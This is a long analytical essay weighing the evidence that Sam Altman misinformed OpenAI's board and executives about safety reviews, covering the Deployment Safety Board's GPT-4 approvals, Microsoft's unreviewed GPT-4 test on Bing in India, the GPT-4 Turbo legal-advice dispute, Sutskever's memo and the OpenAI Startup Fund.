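About two months after Labenz's warning, Altman reportedly told the directors that the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint review body of OpenAI and Microsoft, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one.

Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the DSB's approval. Altman did not mention the test to the directors. One of them was leaving a board meeting when an employee told her about it.

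These incidents add some of the detail missing from Toner's complaint about inaccurate information, but each requires different evidence to judge. A director could check Altman's claim about the approvals. He said nothing about the test in India, so the case against him there depends on what he knew.

### The winter 2022 meeting

Altman most likely made the claim about the approvals in December 2022, though late November is possible. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the affair by the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the claim to winter 2022. This must mean the end of the year, because OpenAI didn't show GPT-4 to outside testers until August. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, also puts the claim in late 2022, in a thread quoted in International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and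 Untrustworthy*.

India seems to have come up on the same occasion. In their investigation, published in April 2026, Farrow and Marantz wrote that as Tasha McCauley left the meeting, an employee pulled her aside and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the passage in *OpenAI #16*.

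So Altman and McCauley were there, and Toner almost certainly was, since she followed up on what Altman said. The board had nine members, and it is unclear how many of the other six attended. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, also worked at OpenAI and, if they were there, could have corrected Altman or added what he left out. Reid Hoffman was also a director of Microsoft and might have known about the test, although a company's directors rarely hear about individual product tests.

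The full agenda is also unclear. But if both incidents involve the same meeting, the directors discussed GPT-4 and the DSB's decisions about it that day, and Altman had an obvious opportunity to mention the test in India.

### Three enhancements, one approval

The fullest early account of the approvals comes from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. In spring 2025 the Journal published *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, an extract from her book about Altman. Al-Sibai notes in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey drew on dozens of interviews with insiders.

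Summarizing Hagey's findings in *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz writes that Altman "explicitly claimed" the joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. DeepLearning.AI calls the enhancements "somewhat controversial". Neither summary names them, so these accounts don't show whether the two without approval were minor conveniences or significant changes in what the model could do.

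Farrow wrote that Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model, and that when Toner requested the documentation, she found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved. This agrees with Hagey on what Altman said, what Toner did about it and roughly what she found. It is worse for Altman in one respect, because in Farrow's account the missing approvals were for the features that people at OpenAI or Microsoft had argued about most, and a director would most have wanted an accurate answer about those. If Altman had simply miscounted, the missing approvals could have been for any of the features.

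The two accounts may not be independent. Toner did the checking, so both probably relied on her, directly or through someone she told. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that Farrow and Marantz conducted more than 100 interviews and had internal documents, including memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, so he could not have recorded a meeting in 2022. Sutskever could have, but it is unclear whether his memos covered these approvals or whether the reporters saw the DSB's paperwork.

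The public evidence about the three enhancements comes mainly from the two journalists rather than from sworn testimony. Toner's reported deposition remarks about the DSB concern the quality of its reviews, not what Altman said about them. A Business Insider report on the second week of *Musk v. Altman*, reposted by Sarkari Forms as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, covers Microsoft's test and the disputed review of a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, but not the three enhancements.

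Even so, this is the strongest test of Toner's claim that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes. He made a specific statement about what an identifiable body had decided, and Toner checked it against that body's records. If Altman told the board there were three approvals and the records showed one, he was wrong. A reader can reach that conclusion without judging Altman's tone, trusting anyone's memory of a long conversation or deciding how much a chief executive ought to volunteer.

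The launch of ChatGPT is a much weaker test, because Altman told the directors nothing about it that anyone could compare with a record.

The paperwork can show what the DSB decided, but not what Altman believed. He presumably learned the status of each feature from his staff, and someone may have told him that all three had been approved. He may have confused a finished review with an approval, or approval for a limited trial with approval for release. The DSB may also have been about to approve the other two, in which case his claim was premature. To show that he lied, one would need something like a message sent to him before the meeting that listed two of the features as still awaiting approval.

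Altman may have been careless rather than deliberately dishonest. A director could disprove his claim with a single request, and a careful liar would have chosen something harder to check, unless he assumed nobody would look. But carelessness would not entirely excuse him. The error made management's record look better than it was, and if he hadn't checked, he sounded more certain than he was to directors who relied on him to know.

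It is unclear how Altman responded when Toner found the discrepancy, or whether he corrected the record with the rest of the board. Knowing this would help in judging his intentions, because someone who had made an honest mistake would have had good reason to correct it quickly.

Altman's public answers have been general. When he testified in May 2026, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he was trustworthy, and Altman said, "I believe so." Asked if he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Almost anyone could truthfully give the second answer, and neither explains where the figure of three approvals came from.

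According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI responded to Toner's podcast interview by citing the outside review of the firing, which had concluded that the board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety. That finding is compatible with Toner's account, since a director can think a product is safe enough and still object when the chief executive misdescribes its review. Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court* summarizes Toner's testimony as saying that the board's main concern was Altman's leadership and relationships with investors, rather than ChatGPT's safety.

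Toner's check also weakens her claim that the board could hardly judge the safety processes, because she asked for the documentation, received it, and found the error. Management presumably supplied the documents, which it would not have done if it had been organising a cover-up.

Toner's defence would be that a board cannot ask for the documents behind everything its chief executive tells it, because it has to believe most of what it hears to get through a meeting. That is reasonable for one meeting, but less reasonable once she knew that the documentation existed and that Altman's account of it could be wrong. The independent directors could then have asked to receive every DSB decision directly, and they still had the votes to insist on it.

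### How the test in India came to light

Microsoft's experiments in India began before GPT-4. In February 2023, Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that "Sydney" was an old codename for a chat feature, based on earlier models, that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023). The dispute is over Microsoft's use of an early version of GPT-4 in its tests there in 2022.

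By late November 2022, testers were complaining about the chatbot on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, according to Futurism. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found that the problems resembled those that became notorious in February 2023, when Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely. The chatbot became erratic in long conversations, so Microsoft limited them to five turns.

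These complaints help date the test, but a complaint about Sydney does not show which model produced the answer, and ordinary users had no way of knowing.

Early press criticism concerned Microsoft's judgement and openness. Semafor pointed out that the company had not at first disclosed its test of the chatbot in India, or what it might have learned from users there, even though transparency was one of its own principles for responsible AI. Whether Microsoft had skipped a required review did not get wider attention until more than a year later.

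In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the DSB's approval for the test. He was helping to organise an open letter that called for more freedom for AI employees to speak about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was his only specific complaint in the article, and that the article said "some employees believed" the test used GPT-4. It also suggested that the charges were thin because agreements with OpenAI forbade employees from saying more.

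Kokotajlo's account was therefore partly second-hand, and Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied it, telling The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. If that had been true, the complaint would have failed, because an old test of an old model might well have needed no new approval.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam Online says it did so after The New Yorker's investigation appeared in April 2026, but that timing is doubtful. The article is a short summary of the investigation, and its writer may have mistaken an earlier admission for a response to it. The confirmation showed that Kokotajlo was right on the point Microsoft had disputed, and that a confident corporate denial can be unreliable. Shaw may have believed what he said, since a large company's spokesman depends on what the engineers tell him, much as a board depends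 on its chief executive.

By then Hagey had reported that the test went ahead without the DSB's approval and that Altman had not told the board. Farrow and Marantz added an account of the conversation with McCauley that followed the meeting. According to Madhyamam, they also reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft against the test.

Rosie Campbell testified about the test at the trial on 7 May 2026. She had joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of advanced AI and how society might prepare for them. According to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026), she said Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. She cited the test as an example of OpenAI's shift from research towards products.

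Although Campbell was a witness for Musk, she said that his own company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. In November 2023 she had signed the employees' letter calling for Altman's return because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought was even less likely to care about safety. The test in India may have been one reason she thought so, since Microsoft had skipped the review.

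The jury watched McCauley's deposition the same day. According to Sarkari Forms, she testified that Altman had wrongly claimed legal advice that GPT-4 Turbo needed no safety review "before its launch in India". This seems to conflate two incidents, since the test in India took place in 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo came out in November 2023. Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's reporting and Slashdot's version of the Business Insider article both treat the legal advice as unrelated to India. The mistake is more likely the reporter's than McCauley's. Her clearest account of the test is therefore the one in The New Yorker.

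### Whether Microsoft broke the rule

The test in India almost certainly needed the DSB's review. Microsoft later wrote that GPT-4 had gone through that review, so the model must have been capable enough to need it. The rule covered first releases and later uses in other products. Giving Bing users access to GPT-4 was at least a later use, and it may have been the first time that members of the public had used the model.

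A pre-release review is supposed to happen before people outside the company use a model, and in this test they were using an unreleased model without knowing it. Microsoft could argue that a small experiment is not a release, since technology companies constantly show new features to a fraction of their users and a joint board could not review every such trial. But it would make little sense to require a review for a product announcement and not for this test.

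A better defence is that the rule may have been less clear at the time. Microsoft published its description in October 2023, and the DSB had been running for only about a year when the test took place. The trials in India had been going on since 2020, so somebody at Microsoft may have made the understandable mistake of thinking that a new model could go into an existing test without a new approval. This defence is harder to believe if OpenAI did advise against the test, because Microsoft would then have known that its partner objected.

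People at OpenAI treated the test in India as a violation. The employee who spoke to McCauley called it a "breach", and Kokotajlo and Campbell both said Microsoft should have obtained the missing review.

Campbell thought that the model tested in India posed little risk in itself but that the precedent mattered, according to TechCrunch's report on the trial. Labenz had likewise thought GPT-4 too weak to cause a catastrophe. But the safeguards on the versions he tried in 2022 were poor, so unless Microsoft added its own filters, users in India may have had a model with weaker safeguards than the one the public later received.

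Mowshowitz takes a graver view, arguing that records of Sydney's behaviour entered the data companies use to train later models, so the deployment plausibly had permanent effects on all future AI systems. The argument is speculative, and it fits the February 2023 launch better than the test, because the launch received far more attention and would have left far more text on the internet. Blaming the test for those effects requires assuming that a DSB review in 2022 would have prevented the launch or changed the chatbot substantially.

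Campbell's point about precedent is more persuasive. The DSB was useful only if both companies consulted it even when they would rather not. Here one of them apparently went ahead against the other's advice, and Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker, "It just was kind of completely ignored." If a breach that does little harm has no consequences, people learn that the review is optional, and they are likely to remember this when a more dangerous model is ready and commercial pressure is greater.

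### Whether Altman knew by the time of the meeting

Some people at OpenAI clearly knew about the test. The employee knew before the meeting ended and already had a word for what had happened. If OpenAI had advised against the test, others knew before it began that Microsoft wanted to run it. One would expect a chief executive to hear about a disagreement with the company's largest investor over its most important unreleased model.

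The evidence is still circumstantial. A technical team could have given the advice without involving Altman, and staff could have learned of the breach only days before the meeting. Madhyamam's summary also says the deployment was not disclosed to OpenAI's leadership at the time, which could mean that Altman did not know either. But "leadership" probably means the board, since the article goes on to describe how McCauley heard about the test informally and how Altman failed to mention it.

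In his 2025 post, Mowshowitz wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, which would make Altman responsible for the breach as well as for not telling the board. That claim is hard to reconcile with the later report that OpenAI had advised against the test, unless Altman overruled his own staff. By 2026 Mowshowitz wrote, more cautiously, that someone at Microsoft had run the test and that Altman had neglected to inform the board.

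Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing. The warning may have been about the wider launch and not the test in India, but it suggests that people at OpenAI were closely following what Microsoft did with the model.

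So Altman probably knew about the test, but an email about it sent to him before the meeting would be much better evidence than any of this.

### Whether he chose not to tell the board

If Altman did not know about the test, he had nothing to withhold, and the fault was in how news of a breach reached him. If he did know, lack of time does not easily explain his silence, because he briefed the directors for many hours. He also seems to have been telling them what the DSB had approved, which would have given them a misleading picture of the review process if he knew that one of the two companies had just bypassed it.

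He also had less excuse than over ChatGPT, because the test in India broke a rule that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on, and GPT-4 was the strongest model OpenAI had made. If Shivon Zilis's recollection is right, the directors had recently complained that they hadn't heard about ChatGPT's launch.

Altman may still have had an innocent reason for not mentioning the test. He may have been waiting to learn what had happened before reporting it, or he may have thought Microsoft should fix the breach. He may have shared Campbell's view that the model was not very dangerous and missed her point about precedent. Farrow and Marantz wrote that he "neglected" to mention the test, which could mean that he forgot or that he hid it. He may plausibly have withheld it on purpose, but nobody is reported to have produced a message showing that he did, or a director's question that he dodged.

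If Brockman and Sutskever attended the meeting and knew about the test in India, then they, like Altman, did not mention it there.

At the trial, Molo asked David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, about complaints that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 without the required review. "If the CEO is withholding that information, it's a big problem," Schizer said. The Mendocino Voice explained that Schizer had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman knew and was giving his opinion on the assumption that Molo would prove the facts.

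In the same newspaper's account, OpenAI's lawyers did not contest the test in their cross-examinations that day. They asked Campbell whether developing AI required enormous computing power of the kind Microsoft supplied, and they challenged Schizer on his ignorance of AI technology. Tech Brew reported that Altman's lawyers later filed a brief accusing Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in his cross-examination. The phrase is too general to count as a denial of this incident. It fairly describes the claim that Altman deliberately hid the test, but Microsoft has confirmed that the test took place.

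The directors had a practical reason to want to know whether Microsoft respected the joint safety review, since this was relevant to how closely OpenAI should tie itself to the company, and on what terms. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023. Zilis voted for the deal before leaving the board that March, so the directors must have considered it around the time of this meeting or soon after. The pending deal would also have given Altman a motive to keep quiet about a breach by Microsoft, although there is no direct evidence that it influenced him. McCauley, at least, had heard about the test by the time she left the building, because an employee happened to ask her about it.

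## GPT-4 Turbo and the disputed legal advice

In 2023 Altman told Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, that the company's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and he gave a different account.

The independent directors did not take part in either conversation and learned about the dispute from Ilya Sutskever, who had learned about it from Murati. But the person who heard the disputed statement has testified about it, while the public record contains no such testimony about the three GPT-4 enhancements.

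### What the three executives said

The jury in *Musk v. Altman* watched Murati's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026, the same day as Toner's. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) gives the fullest report of it. When a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth about the legal department's decision, she answered "No."

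She testified that she spoke to Altman and then to Kwon, and found "misalignment" between them. She said the two men's accounts "were not the same thing". As a precaution, she had the model go through the DSB.

Peters does not name the model, but Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025 does. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked him about a dispute over the DSB involving Altman, Murati and Kwon, which she called "the Turbo matter". She also asked about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, the month of the firing. It is unknown exactly when the conversations took place, but it must have been by that autumn, because the Sutskever memo describes them.

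Murati asked Kwon about this over Slack, and he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression," according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who read the memo for their New Yorker investigation.

It is less clear what Altman said. In Peters's account, he attributed the decision to the legal department. Farrow and Marantz wrote that he cited Kwon, and the memo's heading for the episode, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", supports them. If Altman said that Kwon thought no review was needed, Kwon's reply directly contradicts him, but if he referred only to the legal department, he might have been thinking of another lawyer.

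Eddy may have had this possibility in mind when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure Kwon was still general counsel at the time. Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. If someone else had taken the job, that person's advice to Altman would matter more than Kwon's, but no such advice is public. Murati evidently thought Kwon was the right person to ask, however.

Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review was partly a legal question. The DSB was based on an arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and whether an improved version of a model that had already passed was covered depended partly on the terms of that arrangement. A lawyer could have concluded in good faith that GPT-4 Turbo did not meet the unpublished thresholds for review. That would still have been a weak reason to skip the review, because a new version can behave in new ways regardless of the terms of an agreement.

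### Whether the model was reviewed

Some of the trial coverage gives the impression that GPT-4 Turbo never went through the DSB. Harrison Dupré wrote that Altman had falsely told Murati the lawyers were letting the company skip certain safety protocols, but did not mention that Murati had sent the model for review anyway. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported a stronger claim by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that Altman had released the model without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one.

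Molo put this to David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, the day after the jury watched Murati's deposition. Like the question about India, it was a premise he asked Schizer to assume. Murati, the executive who dealt with the matter, described under oath what she had done. Her testimony is much better evidence than a lawyer's question, so GPT-4 Turbo almost certainly did go through the DSB.

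Sarkari Forms' muddled account of McCauley's testimony does not change this, because it describes what Altman said about the need for a review but not whether one took place.

In published accounts, Murati does not say when the DSB considered the model, what it concluded or whether it asked for changes. The DSB's records could show all of this, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has released them.

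Schizer told the jury that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe. Murati's testimony shows that the model was reviewed, contrary to part of Molo's description. Whether Altman made a false statement about legal advice is still in dispute. If he did, Schizer's opinion still applies, because it did not depend on the model having caused harm. He said that AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, and a chief executive who misstates what a safety process requires is a problem for the board even when a colleague catches the mistake.

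### Murati as a witness

Murati said her criticism of Altman was "completely management related", and she did not describe the episode as a safety scandal. She had a very hard job in a complex organisation and wanted him to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job".

Khaleej Times quotes her as saying she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". The GPT-4 Turbo episode may be an example, but the evidence shows only that Altman and Kwon gave Murati different accounts. Showing that Altman told two people opposite things would also require knowing what he said to Kwon.

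Her "No" is also ambiguous. When asked whether Altman was "telling the truth," she could have answered no because he lied or because what he said was wrong. "Misalignment" is a mild word for a lie. But when the lawyers asked whether by the autumn of 2023 she had found Altman candid, truthful and honest with her, she answered "Not always," according to Harrison Dupré. She seems to have doubted his honesty in general, but she is not reported to have said that he knew his statement about GPT-4 Turbo was false.

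Murati has a commercial reason to want OpenAI to look bad, because she left in 2024 and founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. Her behaviour during the firing was also hard to interpret. According to The Verge (2026), she was by many accounts integral to the events leading up to it, yet she seemed to switch her support to Altman almost immediately. They exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours, discussing at length whether he could return.

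But someone can think a chief executive is unreliable and still believe that dismissing him in this way would wreck the company. Murati testified that the firing had put OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", which a witness trying to vindicate the board would not say. More importantly, Kwon wrote his reply in 2023, before Murati had a rival company to promote and before Musk had sued anyone, so she could not have tailored that message to suit the trial.

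### What Sutskever knew

The episode appears in the first few pages of the 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the independent directors. In Sutskever's deposition, Eddy went through the episode with him and showed that he had seen little of it himself.

Sutskever agreed that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati, and said he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. Eddy asked whether Kwon had been disturbed by his discussions with Altman. Sutskever said he had got this from Murati and believed it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB.

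Eddy asked whether Altman had supported or opposed sending the model there. Sutskever said he had thought he knew at the time, but now realised he had not. He had relied on second-hand knowledge. When she asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but called it "an invitation for further investigation".

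These answers seriously weaken the memo. Its heading accused Altman of lying about the DSB, but Sutskever, who wrote it, did not know whether Altman wanted the review or whether it had taken place. He was senior enough to ask Kwon. He may not have done so because he was keeping his discussions with the independent directors secret from Altman, and asking another executive might have revealed them.

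The answers weaken the underlying claim less. A screenshot of Kwon's message is evidence of what Kwon wrote, whoever passed it on. Its main weakness is that Murati chose what to copy. If Kwon or another lawyer had sent Altman an earlier, reassuring message, it could make Altman's statement more understandable, and Sutskever would not have known to look for it. Murati has also now testified to the central facts herself, so they no longer depend on Sutskever's account.

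McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the legal advice, but she is not reported to have spoken to Kwon or Altman about it. Her source was probably Sutskever's email, which she described receiving, with its "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and lies. Three people have given evidence against Altman on this point, but all of it seems to originate with Murati.

### A misunderstanding or a lie

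Murati heard what Altman told her and read what Kwon wrote to her, but she is not reported to have heard any lawyer advise Altman. What a lawyer told him, if anything, matters most in judging his honesty.

Kwon's reply fits an innocent explanation fairly well. He wrote that he was confused about where Altman had got an "impression", a word people often use when they suspect a misunderstanding. Eddy asked whether Kwon had been disturbed by "his discussions with Sam", which suggests that, at least according to the memo, the two men had talked about the matter. Busy executives often simplify a lawyer's qualified answer. Kwon might have said that the arrangement with Microsoft did not clearly require a review of an upgraded model, and Altman might have heard that no review was needed.

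Altman may also have had no legal advice about the review. He may have assumed that an upgrade didn't need one and mentioned the legal department to make his opinion sound settled. That would be worse than a misunderstanding, even if he believed his opinion was correct, because he would have made up the legal advice supporting it. Or a lawyer may have clearly told him that the model had to go to the DSB, in which case he would have lied to Murati about both the advice and the rule.

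Messages between Altman and the lawyers from before he spoke to Murati would do much to settle this. A note from Kwon reading "probably not required" would support a misunderstanding, while one reading "this needs to go to the DSB" would make a misunderstanding very unlikely. If there were no messages and no lawyer remembered discussing it with him, it would be more likely that Altman made up the advice.

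It would also help to know how Altman reacted when Murati sent the model for review. Someone who had honestly misunderstood would have had little reason to object, so if Altman argued against the review after learning what Kwon had said, that would suggest he had wanted to avoid it all along. Eddy's question about whether he supported or opposed the review shows that OpenAI's lawyers saw why this mattered. But the witness she asked did not know, and her question is not evidence that Altman supported it.

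Altman has not publicly described the conversation. When Molo questioned him in cross-examination about whether he had misled or deceived colleagues, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," according to The Mendocino Voice. Kwon, now OpenAI's chief strategy officer, does not seem to have said anything publicly about the conversation beyond the Slack message. His silence is hard to interpret because he still works for Altman. The message carries some weight for the same reason, since Kwon had no obvious motive to make his chief executive look wrong.

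An OpenAI representative told Farrow and Marantz that the matter was "not a big deal". That is reasonable as far as the model itself is concerned, because Murati had it reviewed. But in that comment the representative did not dispute what Altman said or what Kwon replied, or explain why the two differed.

On this evidence, Altman's statement was probably wrong, at least if he was referring to Kwon. It is much less clear whether he knew that. This was at least the second time in about a year that he had reportedly made the DSB look like less of an obstacle than it was. In the earlier case, he told the directors at a meeting that it had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Careless mistakes should sometimes make the DSB look like more of an obstacle, so two in the same direction count against him. They count only slightly, because his critics chose the examples and people had little reason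 to keep evidence of him insisting on a review that turned out to be unnecessary.

### What it meant for the board

The board accused Altman of a lack of candour in his communications with it, but he made this statement to an executive. It is therefore not an example of the inaccurate information about safety processes that Toner, in her podcast interview, said the directors received. Nobody is reported to have said that Altman told the directors anything false about GPT-4 Turbo. The independent directors learned of the episode from the memo or, at the earliest, from the conversations with Sutskever that led to it.

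They still had good reason to take it seriously. Directors who doubt their chief executive can ask the people who work for him, and Murati was an obvious person to ask about safety reviews. But Altman had given her, too, an account of the rules that Kwon did not recognise. If she had believed it and a director had asked her whether GPT-4 Turbo needed to go to the DSB, she would have said no in good faith.

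## How the independent directors gathered evidence and decided

By the autumn of 2023 the independent directors had found that Altman was wrong about one set of safety approvals. They had also learned, without his help, of the test in India and the launch of ChatGPT. None of this had led them to dismiss him. According to Robertson and colleagues, Toner testified that the firing began when Ilya Sutskever contacted her to say he had serious concerns about Altman.

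### Two executives come forward

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. In his deposition, he said that "planning" was the wrong word, because removal wasn't feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Board departures in 2023 made it feasible, and Sutskever could now cast the deciding vote.

According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified at the trial that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board. His deposition suggests that he thought about removing Altman for a year, then gathered proof when the directors asked for it. Bloomberg Government also reports that he spent the year thinking about it. The difference matters because a year of collecting evidence would have given him plenty of time to check it.

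TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of the affair, reports that Sutskever told Toner he had lost trust in Altman for several reasons, including a tendency to pit senior employees against each other, which is a complaint more about management than about safety.

Mira Murati had put her complaints in writing more than a year before the firing, which makes it hard to dismiss her later criticism as invented for the occasion. In *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, Field describes a document of 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with Altman himself. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", and asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. The passages Field quotes are about priorities, revenue and lines of authority, not safety reviews.

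When Murati raised such issues with Altman, he brought OpenAI's head of HR into their one-to-one meetings for weeks, according to TBPN Digest. He stopped once she made clear she did not intend to share her feedback with the board. If he was trying to keep her from talking to the directors, this was a more direct threat to their oversight than his silence about ChatGPT. But companies often bring in HR when a senior employee makes a serious complaint, and a short digest is weak evidence of his motive.

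Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that Murati approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Toner said in her podcast interview that two executives told the board of "psychological abuse" and provided evidence, as reported in ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*. She probably meant Murati and Sutskever, since she later testified that they had materially advanced the board's own concerns.

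### The memo

After Sutskever discussed Altman with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He thought Adam D'Angelo had most likely made the request, though all three directors may have, and he could not remember when. The request was sensible because the directors had heard Sutskever's opinion of Altman and wanted evidence that did not depend on his memory.

Sutskever responded with the 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against one another. He told Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, that he had been "pretty careful" in writing it and that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

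Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, by disappearing email. When Molo asked why he had not sent it to Altman, Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He used disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak, which he called "a generalized concern."

He also sent the directors a similar memo criticising Greg Brockman, which Musk's lawyers had not obtained when they questioned him. This second memo may explain why accounts differ on length. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of The New Yorker's investigation, refers to roughly seventy pages of Slack messages, HR documents and commentary.

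Sutskever's secrecy made sense if he was right about Altman, who had allies on the board and controlled the company. But it meant Altman could not correct anything in the memo. A disappearing email is also an awkward basis for a decision the directors would soon have to defend to employees, investors and lawyers.

### How well Sutskever checked his evidence

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included her review of Altman and text messages between Altman and Brockman. In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew what he had written.

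| Allegation in the memo | Sutskever's source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Jason Kwon's opinion on reviewing GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
| Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, pushed him out for similar behaviour | Murati, relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer | Did not speak to Lightcap |
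| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, against each other | Murati | Described no check |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him feedback | Material that included Murati's review of him | Did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had been in their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own experience | Knew at first hand what Altman told him |

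When asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". The Y Combinator story had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors, and it is unclear how Lightcap knew it. Yoon's account would have been especially useful, because she could have said whether she was in the meetings to help resolve a complaint or to pressure Murati.

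The allegation about Jakub has the best source, but it shows how freely Sutskever used the word "lying". Altman may have told the two men different things to deceive them, or he may have changed his mind or wanted to avoid an argument. Another section of the memo concerned Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, a roughly three-year-old complaint about indecision.

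In his memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named a third, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He told Eddy he did not know whether anyone had followed up with McGrew or Ryder, and that as far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He did not remember any discussion with the other directors about interviewing any of the three. The independent directors may have made inquiries without telling him, but they have not described any publicly.

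According to the same summary of The New Yorker's investigation, Toner and McCauley saw the memos as confirming concerns they already had. They had reason to, since they could compare what Sutskever wrote with their own experience of Altman, but people are also less inclined to check a document that supports what they already believe.

Sutskever had financial reasons to make concessions to OpenAI's lawyer. Reuters reports that his stake in the company was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and he said in the deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Still, his admissions embarrassed him, and if they were untrue, the people he had not interviewed could easily have contradicted him. He made his remark about "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in reference to GPT-4 Turbo, but it applies to most of the memo.

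However, he has not withdrawn his main accusation, that Altman persistently lied. He confirmed it at the trial and said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. The memo is good evidence of what the chief scientist had come to believe about Altman after years of working with him, but much weaker evidence for most of the particular incidents.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

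The independent directors also had grievances unrelated to the memo. One was the OpenAI Startup Fund, which began investing in other companies in late 2021. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported that it had $175 million in commitments by May 2023 and that its outside investors included Microsoft. Altman had called it a "corporate venture fund", but neither the company nor the nonprofit owned it. Altman was its legal owner, and he also raised its money and decided its investments, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024).

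D'Angelo uncovered the arrangement more or less by accident, according to Toner's account in the deposition extracts Heath published in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. At a dinner, some founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund was structured and whether it conflicted with the interests of OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board, including Altman, to find out, and in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund.

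The independent directors first worried about the fairness of the OpenAI Startup Fund, because OpenAI was contributing to it and giving engineering help to its companies, while the gains might go to people other than OpenAI's investors. They then worried about Altman, who had presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI and had not told them about the fund.

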